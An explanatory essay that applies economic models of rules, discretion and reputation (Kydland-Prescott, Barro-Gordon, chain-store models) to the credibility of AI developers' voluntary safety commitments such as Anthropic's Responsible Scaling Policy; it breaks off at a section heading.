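# Reputation and track records as sources of credibility for AI safety commitments

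## Why would anyone believe a safety promise that nobody can enforce?

In the AI industry, a safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something under stated conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish long policy documents consisting largely of such statements. The developers write these documents, judge whether they have met the terms, and can change the terms. Calling a statement a commitment therefore doesn't mean that anyone can enforce it. Outsiders want to know how credible a commitment is, meaning how likely the developer is to keep it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

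Governments have relied heavily on unenforceable safety promises. In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven technology companies, but O'Brien and Miller reported that it did not say who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

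Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s with governments and central banks whose promises no court will enforce.

### Plans that are best to announce and not best to carry out

Suppose a teacher announces a test for Friday so that the class will study. By Friday morning the class has studied, so the test has achieved its purpose. Holding it would now mean an evening of marking for the teacher and an unpleasant hour for the students, so everyone would be happier to skip it. But students who foresee this on Monday will not study. Economists call the teacher's plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce in advance but no longer the best to carry out once others have relied on it.

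Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how general the problem is. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees. Patents are another example. A government wants to promise protection so that inventors will do the work, but once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy it.

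The formal argument needs only two periods. Write π₂ for the policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ for what the public does in each period, and S for the welfare of society. The public's first-period behaviour depends on the policy it expects later, so x₁ is a function X₁ of π₂ (and of first-period policy), while x₂ is a function X₂ of x₁ and the policies. A planner choosing the whole plan in advance sets

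∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

A planner who waits until the second period and then chooses the best policy sets only the first two terms to zero. By then x₁ is fixed, so the planner ignores the last term, which captures the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour. The two answers agree only if the public's earlier behaviour did not depend on the later policy or did not affect welfare.

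Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. If the public expects stable prices, a policymaker therefore gains from a little surprise inflation. The public understands this and comes to expect more inflation, up to the point where the policymaker no longer wants to exceed what it expects. The economy ends up with too much inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

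Better motives would not change the result. Kydland and Prescott deny that policymakers go wrong because they are "stupid or evil", and they also rule out short-sightedness, since the policymaker in their model weighs the entire future at every step. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explaining the pair's Nobel prize in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stressed that the problem requires neither a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor an unforeseen shock. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, noted that it arises even in a society of households with identical tastes. A benevolent planner does what is best from today onward, and does so again tomorrow, when today's expectations are already in the past. The argument does not apply to someone who values keeping promises for their own sake, which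 is a different motive from wanting the best outcome.

This gave economists a new way to state an old dispute about rules and discretion. A rule binds the policymaker to an announced plan, while discretion lets it choose again each time. The survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that the case for rules looked weak before 1977 because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would prescribe. Work on time inconsistency showed that such a policymaker can copy the actions a rule would require, but not the expectations people form when they know the rule will hold. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) accordingly defines discretion by its lack of any guarantee about future behaviour.

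Kydland and Prescott therefore advised that rules be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's, first published in September 2023, is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The central promise in such a document is that if a model shows a given capability, the developer will have a specified safeguard in place or stop work.

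Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises specific safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic promised safeguards called ASL-3 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by attackers other than states. If tests could not show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 version committed Anthropic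 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Parts of the conditional commitment were unspecified. Version 2.2 had a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic promised "ASL-4" safeguards for models that crossed it, but had not yet defined them and planned to do so in a later update. Where ASL-3 safeguards were necessary but not ready, the company undertook to "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, which left much to the judgement of whoever was deciding at the time.

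Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December. The officer also interprets the policy. The same two people propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

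Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is almost no notice compared with the two-year delay Kydland and Prescott proposed. There is a serious argument for keeping the policy easy to amend. The company wrote in version 2.2 that it could not anticipate the right safeguards for models far beyond the current frontier, and a rule that fixed the wrong ones for years could do harm. Still, a policy that its author can amend without notice is worded as a rule but leaves the author much of the discretion a rule is meant to remove. The need for board approval limits that discretion somewhat.

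### When the promise falls due

A developer sets a threshold before any of its models has reached it. When Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, all its models were under the lower ASL-2 standard, so the promise about weapons-capable models did not restrict any product it sold. But the company could benefit immediately from the trust of people who read the promise.

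A safety promise looks more expensive to keep once a model crosses the threshold, because the company has already paid to train the model and every week of delay costs it revenue. The sums are very large. Basu reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those figures are for whole companies and are a poor guide to the value of any single release, but much of what investors are paying for is models that do not exist yet.

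Economists would call the immediate gain from breaking a believed promise the "temptation." Here it arises after the people who believed the promise have already acted on it. Recruits have joined, customers have built products, and legislators have turned to other business. In the two-period model, x₁ is already fixed, so the calculation no longer includes the part that made the promise worth giving.

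A safety promise differs from a patent because a safeguard keeps reducing the chance of a disaster that would hurt the developer along with everyone else, whereas protecting an invention serves no further purpose once it exists. The model therefore predicts that a developer will adopt safeguards somewhat weaker or later than it announced, not that it will abandon them as soon as they become expensive. Once an AI system is finished, the people responsible may sincerely conclude that holding it back would only let less careful rivals set the pace. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it stopped promising to meet its full safety standard regardless of what other companies did.

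### Who acts on these promises

A safety promise creates an inconsistency only if people act on it, because otherwise the developer has nothing to exploit later. Several audiences do act on such promises, in different ways.

The best evidence concerns staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no numbers. But his account is plausible, because leading AI researchers can usually choose between employers, and those who believe a company's promises will help it build models they might otherwise have refused to work on.

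Amodei sees a similar effect, less regularly, among customers and the media. A business that trusts a developer's safeguards will connect the developer's models to its own systems and data, and cannot easily remove the models afterwards.

Investors are in a more awkward position because they supply capital based on a company's expected future, which a promise to stop work can threaten as well as protect. The prospectus that Basu describes warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would put off its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Someone who buys shares after a warning like the one in the prospectus may want the developer to keep its promises because a catastrophe would wipe out the investment, or may hope that it will be flexible about them when the time comes.

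Governments that believe a safety promise mostly respond by waiting to legislate. The signatories of the September accord agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. In the text quoted by Webindia123's *Trump-Tech crazrs sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they also conceded that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". A government can wait as long as it finds such promises believable, but if they fail, it will need time to catch up.

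Rival developers read one another's policies closely. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that it hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies. A developer has less reason to continue past a dangerous threshold if it believes its competitors will stop there too. The general public has the fewest choices and the least information. People who believe the promises use the products and do not press politicians to intervene. The accord's signatories also had the public in mind, since they said their controls would give it confidence in the technology.

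### Grounds for belief

An audience might believe a promise because someone else will enforce it, and to a limited extent this is now true of AI safety promises. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Where a law applies, a developer has legal obligations as well as its own promises. But the laws and the promises only partly overlap. Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary and addresses some legal requirements in separate documents, and a developer can promise much more than the law requires.

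A different kind of reason to believe a promise is the character of whoever makes it. Some people and organisations keep their word even when doing so is against their interests, and an audience that knew it was dealing with one of them could trust the promise. Amodei makes a claim of this sort when he says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But outsiders cannot observe character directly, and the leaders who made a promise may have left by the time it falls due.

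A promiser also has an interest in being believed again. If the teacher cancels Friday's test, nobody will study for the next one. A developer that expects to need the trust of recruits, customers and governments next year has something to lose by breaking its word now, even if no court can enforce the promise and its managers are no better than anyone else's. Kydland and Prescott had found no mechanism to make later decision-makers care about the expectations people had formed earlier. Repeated dealings can provide one, and Barro and Gordon later built this idea into a model of central banking.

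At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company might do this out of principle or because it had worked out what its good name was worth, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. Reputation, as economists use the word, is the second motive. The question here is how much an AI developer stands to lose by not being believed again, and whether that is enough to outweigh what it can earn from a finished model.

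## How does the prospect of future dealings make a promise credible?

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out how far a central bank's wish to be believed in the future can make it keep its promises. In the main version of their model, a policymaker who fears losing the public's trust can credibly promise low inflation, but not zero.

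### What a breach would gain

Time in the model runs in periods. At the start of each one, people form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and act on it, for example by signing wage contracts or buying government bonds at a fixed interest rate. The policymaker then chooses actual inflation, π, and tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The positive number a sets how serious the harm is, and because π is squared, each extra point of inflation hurts more than the one before. The second term is the gain from surprise inflation, π − πᵉ, which is the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The positive number b is the gain from each point of surprise. Surprise inflation raises employment, as in Kydland and Prescott's model, and also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon put the American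 public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion, roughly what the Federal Reserve earned in a year from creating money.

Suppose first that nothing the policymaker does now affects what people expect later. It then takes πᵉ as given and chooses the inflation rate that minimises z. Setting the derivative, aπ − b, to zero gives

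π = b/a.

People can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a. Because nobody is surprised, the second term disappears and the remaining cost is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/2a. This is the outcome under discretion.

If a binding rule fixed inflation in advance, people would expect whatever the rule prescribed. Surprise inflation would be impossible, so the best rule is π = 0, with a cost of zero.

Now let people believe a promise of zero inflation while the policymaker remains free to break it. The best breach is again π = b/a, because the gain from another point of surprise does not depend on what people expected. The cost is now b²/2a − b(b/a) = −b²/2a, which is lower than the cost of keeping the promise. The difference, b²/2a, is the temptation. The economist John Taylor, in *Comments on the Barro and Gordon paper*, set out the outcomes in a table much like this one:

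| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero and the policymaker breaks it | b/a | 0 | −b²/2a |
| People believe a promise of zero and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | b/a | b/a | b²/2a |

The top row is the best outcome for everyone, including the public, because in this model surprise inflation partly corrects for taxes and benefits that discourage work. But the policymaker can reach that outcome only by fooling people, which it can't do regularly if they understand its incentives.

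### What a breach would cost

Barro and Gordon add the assumption that people trust the policymaker's announcement for this period if last period's inflation matched what they expected, and otherwise expect b/a. When people expect b/a, the policymaker can do no better than deliver it. That makes their expectations correct, so they trust the policymaker again in the next period. A breach therefore leads to one period of distrust. People expect b/a during that period because it is the best forecast of what a policymaker without their trust would choose, not because they want to punish the breach.

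During the period of distrust the policymaker bears the cost of discretion, b²/2a, where it would otherwise have borne none. That loss comes later, so it counts for less. The discount factor, q, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the policymaker gives to the next period relative to this one. Barro and Gordon call the discounted loss the enforcement:

enforcement = q · b²/2a

A promise is credible if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. For a promise of zero inflation, the temptation is b²/2a and the enforcement is q times that, so the promise fails for any q below 1. Breaking it gains the policymaker exactly as much today as it loses tomorrow, and the policymaker cares less about tomorrow. People can work this out, so they never believe the promise. A policymaker who announces zero inflation gets inflation of b/a, the same as if it had announced nothing.

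### The best promise the policymaker can keep

Suppose the policymaker announces a positive rate, π*, somewhere below b/a. Keeping this promise costs (a/2)π*². Breaking it means choosing b/a, which costs b²/2a − b(b/a − π*). Subtracting the second from the first gives

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π*)².

After a breach, inflation next period will be b/a where it would have been π*, so

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π*²].

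Raising π* slightly above zero reduces the temptation a good deal, because less room remains for surprise. It hardly reduces the enforcement, because harm grows with the square of inflation and a little inflation does almost none. At some point the two are therefore equal. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π*) leaves b/a − π* = q(b/a + π*), and solving for π* gives

π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

This is the lowest inflation rate the policymaker can credibly promise when distrust lasts one period. Economists call the result a reputational equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the policymaker keeps its promises because the harm from losing trust would be at least as large as the gain from breaking them. The table gives the rate for several values of q. The last column covers the case in which people never trust the policymaker again.

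| Discount factor q | Lowest credible inflation, as a share of b/a | Resulting cost, as a share of the cost of discretion | Lowest credible inflation if distrust is permanent, as a share of b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.60 |

A patient policymaker gets very close to the ideal. A policymaker that gives the next period only a fifth of the weight of the current one removes a third of the excess inflation. Every rate in the table is a multiple of b/a, so the values of a and b affect the level of inflation but not these shares. The shares stay the same because a larger gain from surprise raises the temptation and the enforcement equally.

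A period is how long the policymaker can benefit from a breach before expectations adjust. The slower people are to react, the longer the period and the lower q. If the policymaker gives next year a weight of 0.9 but people take two years to react, q is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lowest credible rate doubles to about a tenth of b/a.

### How long distrust lasts

In their 1981 paper, Barro and Gordon had already sketched a harsher version in which people who have seen one breach expect discretion for ever. The policymaker then loses b²/2a in every later period, and the present value of the loss is

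(q + q² + q³ + …) · b²/2a = [q/(1 − q)] · b²/2a.

This is at least as large as the temptation when q/(1 − q) is at least 1, which means q is at least one half. Permanent distrust therefore makes the ideal promise of zero inflation credible for a policymaker who is even moderately patient. Shorter punishments do almost as well. Two periods of distrust are enough if q is above about 0.62, and three are enough if q is above about 0.54.

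When q is below one half, the ideal promise fails however long people remember. The lowest credible rate under permanent distrust is then (b/a)(1 − 2q). For q = 0.2, this is 0.60(b/a), only slightly better than the 0.67(b/a) that a single period of distrust achieves, because the threat of longer distrust does little to restrain a policymaker who barely cares about the future.

The threshold of one half depends on the exact form of the cost. *Sustainable monetary policy and inflation expectations* (Armenter, 2016) studies a close variant in which surprise inflation becomes less valuable as output approaches its target. In that variant, the threat of permanent distrust sustains the ideal policy once the discount factor reaches 1/(2 + κ²), where κ measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output. This threshold is always below one half, so reputation can sustain the policy even when the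 policymaker is slightly less patient than the original model requires.

In Barro and Gordon's model, a longer punishment has no drawback because people believe only promises that the policymaker will keep, so the punishment never takes place. They remark that a form of "capital punishment" would therefore be best in the model. Longer punishments would have a drawback if chance events also affected inflation, because people would sometimes punish a policymaker who had kept its word. The argument also works only if the relationship has no known last period, because in that period the policymaker would have no reason to protect people's trust.

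### Earning trust in calm times

The gain from surprise varies, and Barro and Gordon expect it to be high in recessions and in wars, when a government badly needs revenue. A fixed promise can fail then. For example, if breaking a promise causes permanent distrust and q = 0.9, a policymaker will keep a promise of zero inflation unless the gain from surprise temporarily rises to more than three times its usual value.

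A promise that varies with circumstances can do better. Suppose the policymaker learns this period's gain from surprise, bₜ, before it acts, while people have to form their expectations earlier and know only the average, b̄. If enforcement were no problem, the best rule would be

πₜ = (bₜ − b̄)/a.

Inflation under this rule averages zero, so people expect zero. It is positive in emergencies, when surprise is most valuable, and negative in calm times. Barro and Gordon say that in calm times the policymaker "bites the bullet" by tightening monetary policy enough to cause a recession. The recession does no good by itself, and when the moment comes everyone would prefer stable prices. But if the policymaker kept inflation at zero in calm times and still inflated in emergencies, average inflation would be positive. People would come to expect it, and inflation in an emergency would be less of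 a surprise. The policymaker therefore accepts a recession when surprise has little value, to keep expected inflation low for emergencies.

The enforceable version of this rule has the same shape with a somewhat higher average. When q is constant it is

πₜ = bₜ/a − (b̄/a) · 2q/(1 + q).

Suppose q = 0.9 and calm periods and emergencies are equally common. If the gain from surprise is half its average in calm periods and one and a half times its average in emergencies, inflation is −0.45 b̄/a in calm periods and 0.55 b̄/a in emergencies. It averages 0.05 b̄/a, the same as under the best fixed promise. If the policymaker also cares less about the future in an emergency, as Barro and Gordon expect of governments at war, inflation has to rise further, because people would not believe a promise to keep it low.

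Barro and Gordon describe the policymaker's sacrifice in calm times as an investment in credibility, which lowers the inflation people expect on average. People in this model know the policymaker's aims from the start, so the sacrifice does not improve their opinion of its character. They will keep trusting it after a burst of inflation only if they can confirm that the circumstances justified one under the rule.

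### From inflation to safeguards

For an AI developer that has published a frontier safety framework, the terms of the model translate as follows.

| Central bank | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Inflation, π | How far the safeguards in place fall short of the full standard the developer has announced |
| Expected inflation, πᵉ | The shortfall that recruits, customers and governments expect when they decide whether to rely on the developer |
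| Harm from inflation, a | How quickly the developer's own losses from accidents, misuse and lawsuits grow as the shortfall grows |
| Gain from surprise, b | What the developer gains from each unit of shortfall that nobody expected |
| Discretion, b/a | Audiences expect the shortfall that suits the developer, and they are right |
| Temptation | The gain from releasing a model with weaker safeguards than audiences believe it has |
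| Enforcement | The present value of the recruits, sales and political goodwill that the developer loses afterwards |
| Discount factor, q | How much the developer cares about the next round of dealings, including how likely it is to need the same people's trust again |
| Length of punishment | How long audiences go on assuming the worst |

Suppose a developer has promised full safeguards for its next model, and finishing them would delay the release by three months. Customers who believe the promise will connect the model to sensitive systems on the day it comes out. If the developer releases the model early with the safeguards half finished, it earns three months of revenue, some of it from customers who would have stayed away had they known. Once customers find out, they assume the developer will skimp on safeguards again whenever that is profitable, so next year they buy less or insist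 on expensive checks of their own. The developer keeps its promise if next year's loss, discounted, is at least as large as this year's gain.

The model's most useful lesson here is that a modest promise can be credible when an ideal one is not. If a developer announces the full standard when everyone can see that meeting it will not be in the developer's interest, it gets no more trust than if it had announced nothing. If it announces a smaller set of safeguards that it will find worth keeping, people can rely on those.

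Anthropic's policy has been closer to this pattern since February 2026. It now lists safeguards that the company promises to maintain whatever its competitors do, and a separate, more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". GovAI gives the ASL-3 protections, which were already in place, as an example of what Anthropic still promises unconditionally. Security strong enough to stop theft by states now appears only among the recommendations. In the model's terms, the industry-wide standard corresponds to zero inflation, and the distance between the two lists corresponds to π*.

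It is less clear how much the older, stronger promise was worth. Researchers at GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, which fits the model's account of an ideal promise that people do not believe. But they also report that many readers took the pause commitment to be binding, and they argue that it raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Everyone in the model does the same calculation, but a real audience includes people who believe more than they should. A promise that experts find too good to be credible may still restrain a developer that does not want to disappoint the others.

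A developer that makes a modest promise may also be able to make a stronger one credibly. If a breach brings one period of distrust, every rate from π* up to b/a is credible, because the policymaker would keep any of those promises. So a developer that keeps its word has not necessarily promised as much as it could. GovAI thought that Anthropic could have gone further without giving up much, for example by committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or by requiring the board's approval before it released models above a certain capability. To judge such a claim, outsiders would need to know how much the company would gain from a breach and how much it values future trust, and the company knows both far better than they do.

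The argument about calm times also has a partial counterpart in AI development. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 with a reasonable burden on its operations. It applied them even to models that had come close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. This resembles a policymaker that accepts a small loss in calm times. But in the model, the sacrifice gives the policymaker freedom to act in an emergency only under a rule that people already know. A developer that was strict in 2025 and later relaxes its safeguards under pressure cannot expect people to treat the change as part of its original commitment unless it said beforehand what would count as an emergency.

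### Where the comparison strains

The central bank in the model wants what the public wants, and its cost z is society's cost. An AI developer's revenue goes to its owners and staff, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The value of a is therefore smaller for the developer than for society, which makes the shortfall larger at every value of q.

A developer also saves money and time by using weaker safeguards even when everyone knows that it is doing so, whereas the central bank gains from inflation only when it surprises people. A small change to the model shows why this matters. Let each unit of shortfall save the developer an amount c whether or not people expect it, so that its cost becomes

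z = (a/2)π² − cπ − b(π − πᵉ).

If people believed every promise and the developer kept every promise, it would choose to promise a shortfall of c/a. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, with everything measured from that point, and the best credible promise under one period of distrust is

π* = c/a + (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

As q approaches 1, the second part vanishes and the first remains. Even perfect reputation can hold a developer only to the standard that suits the developer once it accounts for trust, rather than the standard the public would choose.

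Bassetto (2017), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Rules and their Interaction*, describes a remedy economists have proposed for central banks, which is to hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do. Doing so raises a, which lowers the inflation people expect. An AI company could do something similar by giving the final say on releases to a person or board that cares more about safety than the shareholders do. Raising a reduces both parts of π*, including the part that reputation cannot reduce.

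Anyone can also check a central bank's promise against the inflation figures that statistical offices publish every month. No office publishes a comparable figure for how far an AI developer's safeguards fall short of what it promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' policies in detail, but it covers only what the documents promise and warns that it may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Sometimes even the developer cannot tell whether a promise applies yet. Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because tests could not settle whether a model had passed them.

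Taylor raised a doubt that applies to both kinds of institution. If a committee sets policy and its members change every period, the last committee's actions tell people little about what the next one will do. People then have no reason to expect more inflation after a breach, so policymakers lose that reason to keep their promise. A company has more continuity than such a committee, but a developer that replaces its chief executive or safety leadership may lose some of the trust it has earned, and may also escape some of the distrust.

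### How a scattered public agrees on a punishment

Barro and Gordon acknowledged a weakness in their model, which is that it has many equilibria, or outcomes in which everyone's expectations are correct and nobody gains by acting differently. Every inflation rate between π* and b/a can be an equilibrium, and the range depends on the length of punishment. The discretionary rate, b/a, is always an equilibrium, because if people expect it whatever the policymaker has done in the past, the policymaker has no reason to choose a lower rate.

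The same could happen to AI developers. If recruits and customers assume that every company will drop its safety promises when they become expensive, a company that keeps its promises earns no extra trust, so it may as well drop them. The assumption then proves correct, but if recruits and customers had expected the same companies to keep their promises, they would have been right about that too.

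Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, wrote that such models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". People don't have to cooperate, since each is only trying to forecast inflation, but they do have to arrive at the same forecast, including how long they will expect the worst after a breach. Rogoff showed that they could also punish more severely by expecting inflation above b/a for a period, and the policymaker would have to deliver that inflation before regaining their trust. He did not find this plausible, but offered it to show how much the model leaves open.

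QuantEcon's *Credible Government Policies*, an online lecture based on later work by the economist Thomas Sargent, computes the best and worst equilibria of a similar model for a patient government with a discount factor of 0.95. The government's payoff is about −15 in the best equilibrium and about −63 in the worst, compared with about −39 under permanent discretion. The best equilibrium has no inflation. In the worst, the government produces more inflation than it would under discretion because people would punish it for producing less. Sargent concluded that the theory "replaces pessimism with agnosticism".

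Barro and Gordon answered that the policymaker chooses the equilibrium by announcing it. The policymaker names an inflation rate in an initial period, and people judge its conduct by that rate as long as it is one the policymaker would keep. The policymaker therefore names the best such rate. This works for a given length of punishment, but they admitted that they had "no satisfactory way" to explain which length people would settle on. They noted that models in which people are unsure of the policymaker's aims sometimes have only one equilibrium, but they did not develop such a model.

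Rogoff was not persuaded by the appeal to announcements, because a government has obvious reasons to make false ones. He thought people would pay attention only to those it backed with concrete measures. He also objected that in these equilibria a tiny breach destroys as much trust as an enormous one. If distrust grew in proportion to the breach, many of the equilibria might disappear, including some of the good ones. This objection also applies to AI, since few customers would react as strongly to a safety report published a week late as to the release of a model with no safeguards. A developer that expects leniency for small breaches may commit many of them.

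Armenter showed that a market price can bring people's expectations about a central bank together. In his model, if the short-term interest rate settles at the level that matches the lowest sustainable inflation, the only expectation consistent with that rate is the best equilibrium. No comparable market price isolates what people expect of an AI company's safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that there is also no forum where AI companies must justify their safety decisions, so people who suspect a breach have no common occasion to reach a verdict.

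An outside penalty can also help. Cunha's *Equilibrium multiplicity and uniqueness under inflation targeting* adds to the Barro–Gordon model a fixed penalty that the central bank incurs whenever inflation differs from its announced target, and finds that this reduces the number of equilibria. The penalty can be smaller than the temptation because the loss of reputation already offsets part of it. With one period of distrust, the penalty only has to cover the remaining gap, (1 − q) · b²/2a. If a breach would earn a developer $1 billion and q is 0.9, a penalty of $100 million would make even the ideal promise credible. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is too little to cover such a gap, but an official finding that a company had broken its word would at least give its scattered audiences the same event to react to.

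## What can a record of kept promises tell outsiders about a developer?

In Barro and Gordon's model, everyone knows what the policymaker wants, so keeping a promise cannot improve anyone's opinion of the policymaker. Real audiences, such as a developer's potential recruits, are less certain. They may wonder whether the developer keeps its word on principle or only when doing so benefits it, and they have little evidence except its past conduct. A second family of models treats reputation as a belief about what an actor is like. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) define reputation as what others believe about an actor's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour.

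The simplest models of reputation have two types of actor. A committed type always keeps its word, and an opportunistic type keeps it only when it benefits from doing so. The actor knows its own type, but everyone else has to infer it.

### How a small doubt deters rivals

The early models of reputation were about a chain store with a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open. If a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. The store wants rivals to believe that it will always start a price war.

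The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this threat fails when everyone knows how many towns there are. In the last town, the store has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market. Fighting in the second-last town therefore achieves nothing, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Even a rival who had watched the store fight a hundred times would expect it to share the market.

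Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. In their model, a rival gains b from sharing the market, where b is between 0 and 1, and loses 1 − b in a price war. With n towns to go, the rival stays away if it thinks the chance that the store enjoys price wars is greater than bⁿ. If b is one half, a believed chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out while ten or more towns remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1024. With more than ten towns to go, even an ordinary store would certainly fight a rival that did open, because conceding once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy price wars and bring in all the later rivals.

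The bluff becomes less reliable near the end. If rivals start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, they stay out until three towns remain. The next rival then opens, and an ordinary store fights it only one time in three. If the store does fight, rivals raise their estimate to 25%.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result. They stress that if rivals had no doubt about the store's type, its past behaviour would be "utterly irrelevant in forecasting future behavior". In their model, a store values a reputation more, and will pay more to acquire it, when it has more dealings ahead and cares more about them. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the further point that the result can hold even if every rival knows the store dislikes fighting, as long as the rivals are not sure that the others know it too. Similarly, a recruit who has privately concluded that an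 AI company is opportunistic can still expect it to behave well while it has other people to impress.

### How much a kept promise should change a belief

Let α be the probability that outsiders give to a developer being committed, and p the chance that an opportunist would have kept a particular promise. A committed developer keeps it for certain. If outsiders see the developer keep the promise, Bayes' rule gives their new belief as

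α′ = α / [α + (1 − α)p].

Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a developer is committed and a 70% chance that it is an opportunist. The developer makes ten easy promises, such as publishing a report by a certain date. A committed developer would keep them all. An opportunist would keep each one 95% of the time, so its chance of keeping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the developer keeps all ten, outsiders should raise their estimate that it is committed to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), or about 42%.

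Suppose instead that the developer makes one promise that is hard to keep, such as holding back a finished model until its safeguards are ready, and that an opportunist would keep it 20% of the time. If the developer keeps it, the belief rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. Keeping a second promise of the same kind would raise it to 91%. A developer would need to keep more than thirty easy promises to gain as much trust as it gets from keeping a single hard one.

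Even 42% is probably too high for the ten easy promises, because the calculation treats each one as a separate chance for an opportunist to break its word. An opportunist keeps promises when doing so benefits it, so if the ten are alike, whatever leads it to keep one will lead it to keep the rest. In the extreme case, keeping all ten is no stronger evidence than keeping one, and the belief rises only to 31%.

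The result for the harder promise depends heavily on the 20% chance that an opportunist would have kept it, which outsiders have to estimate. If they put that chance at 60%, because the delay was short or the publicity valuable, the belief rises only to 42%, the same as after ten easy promises. A record is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of what the developer gave up.

### How long an opportunist imitates

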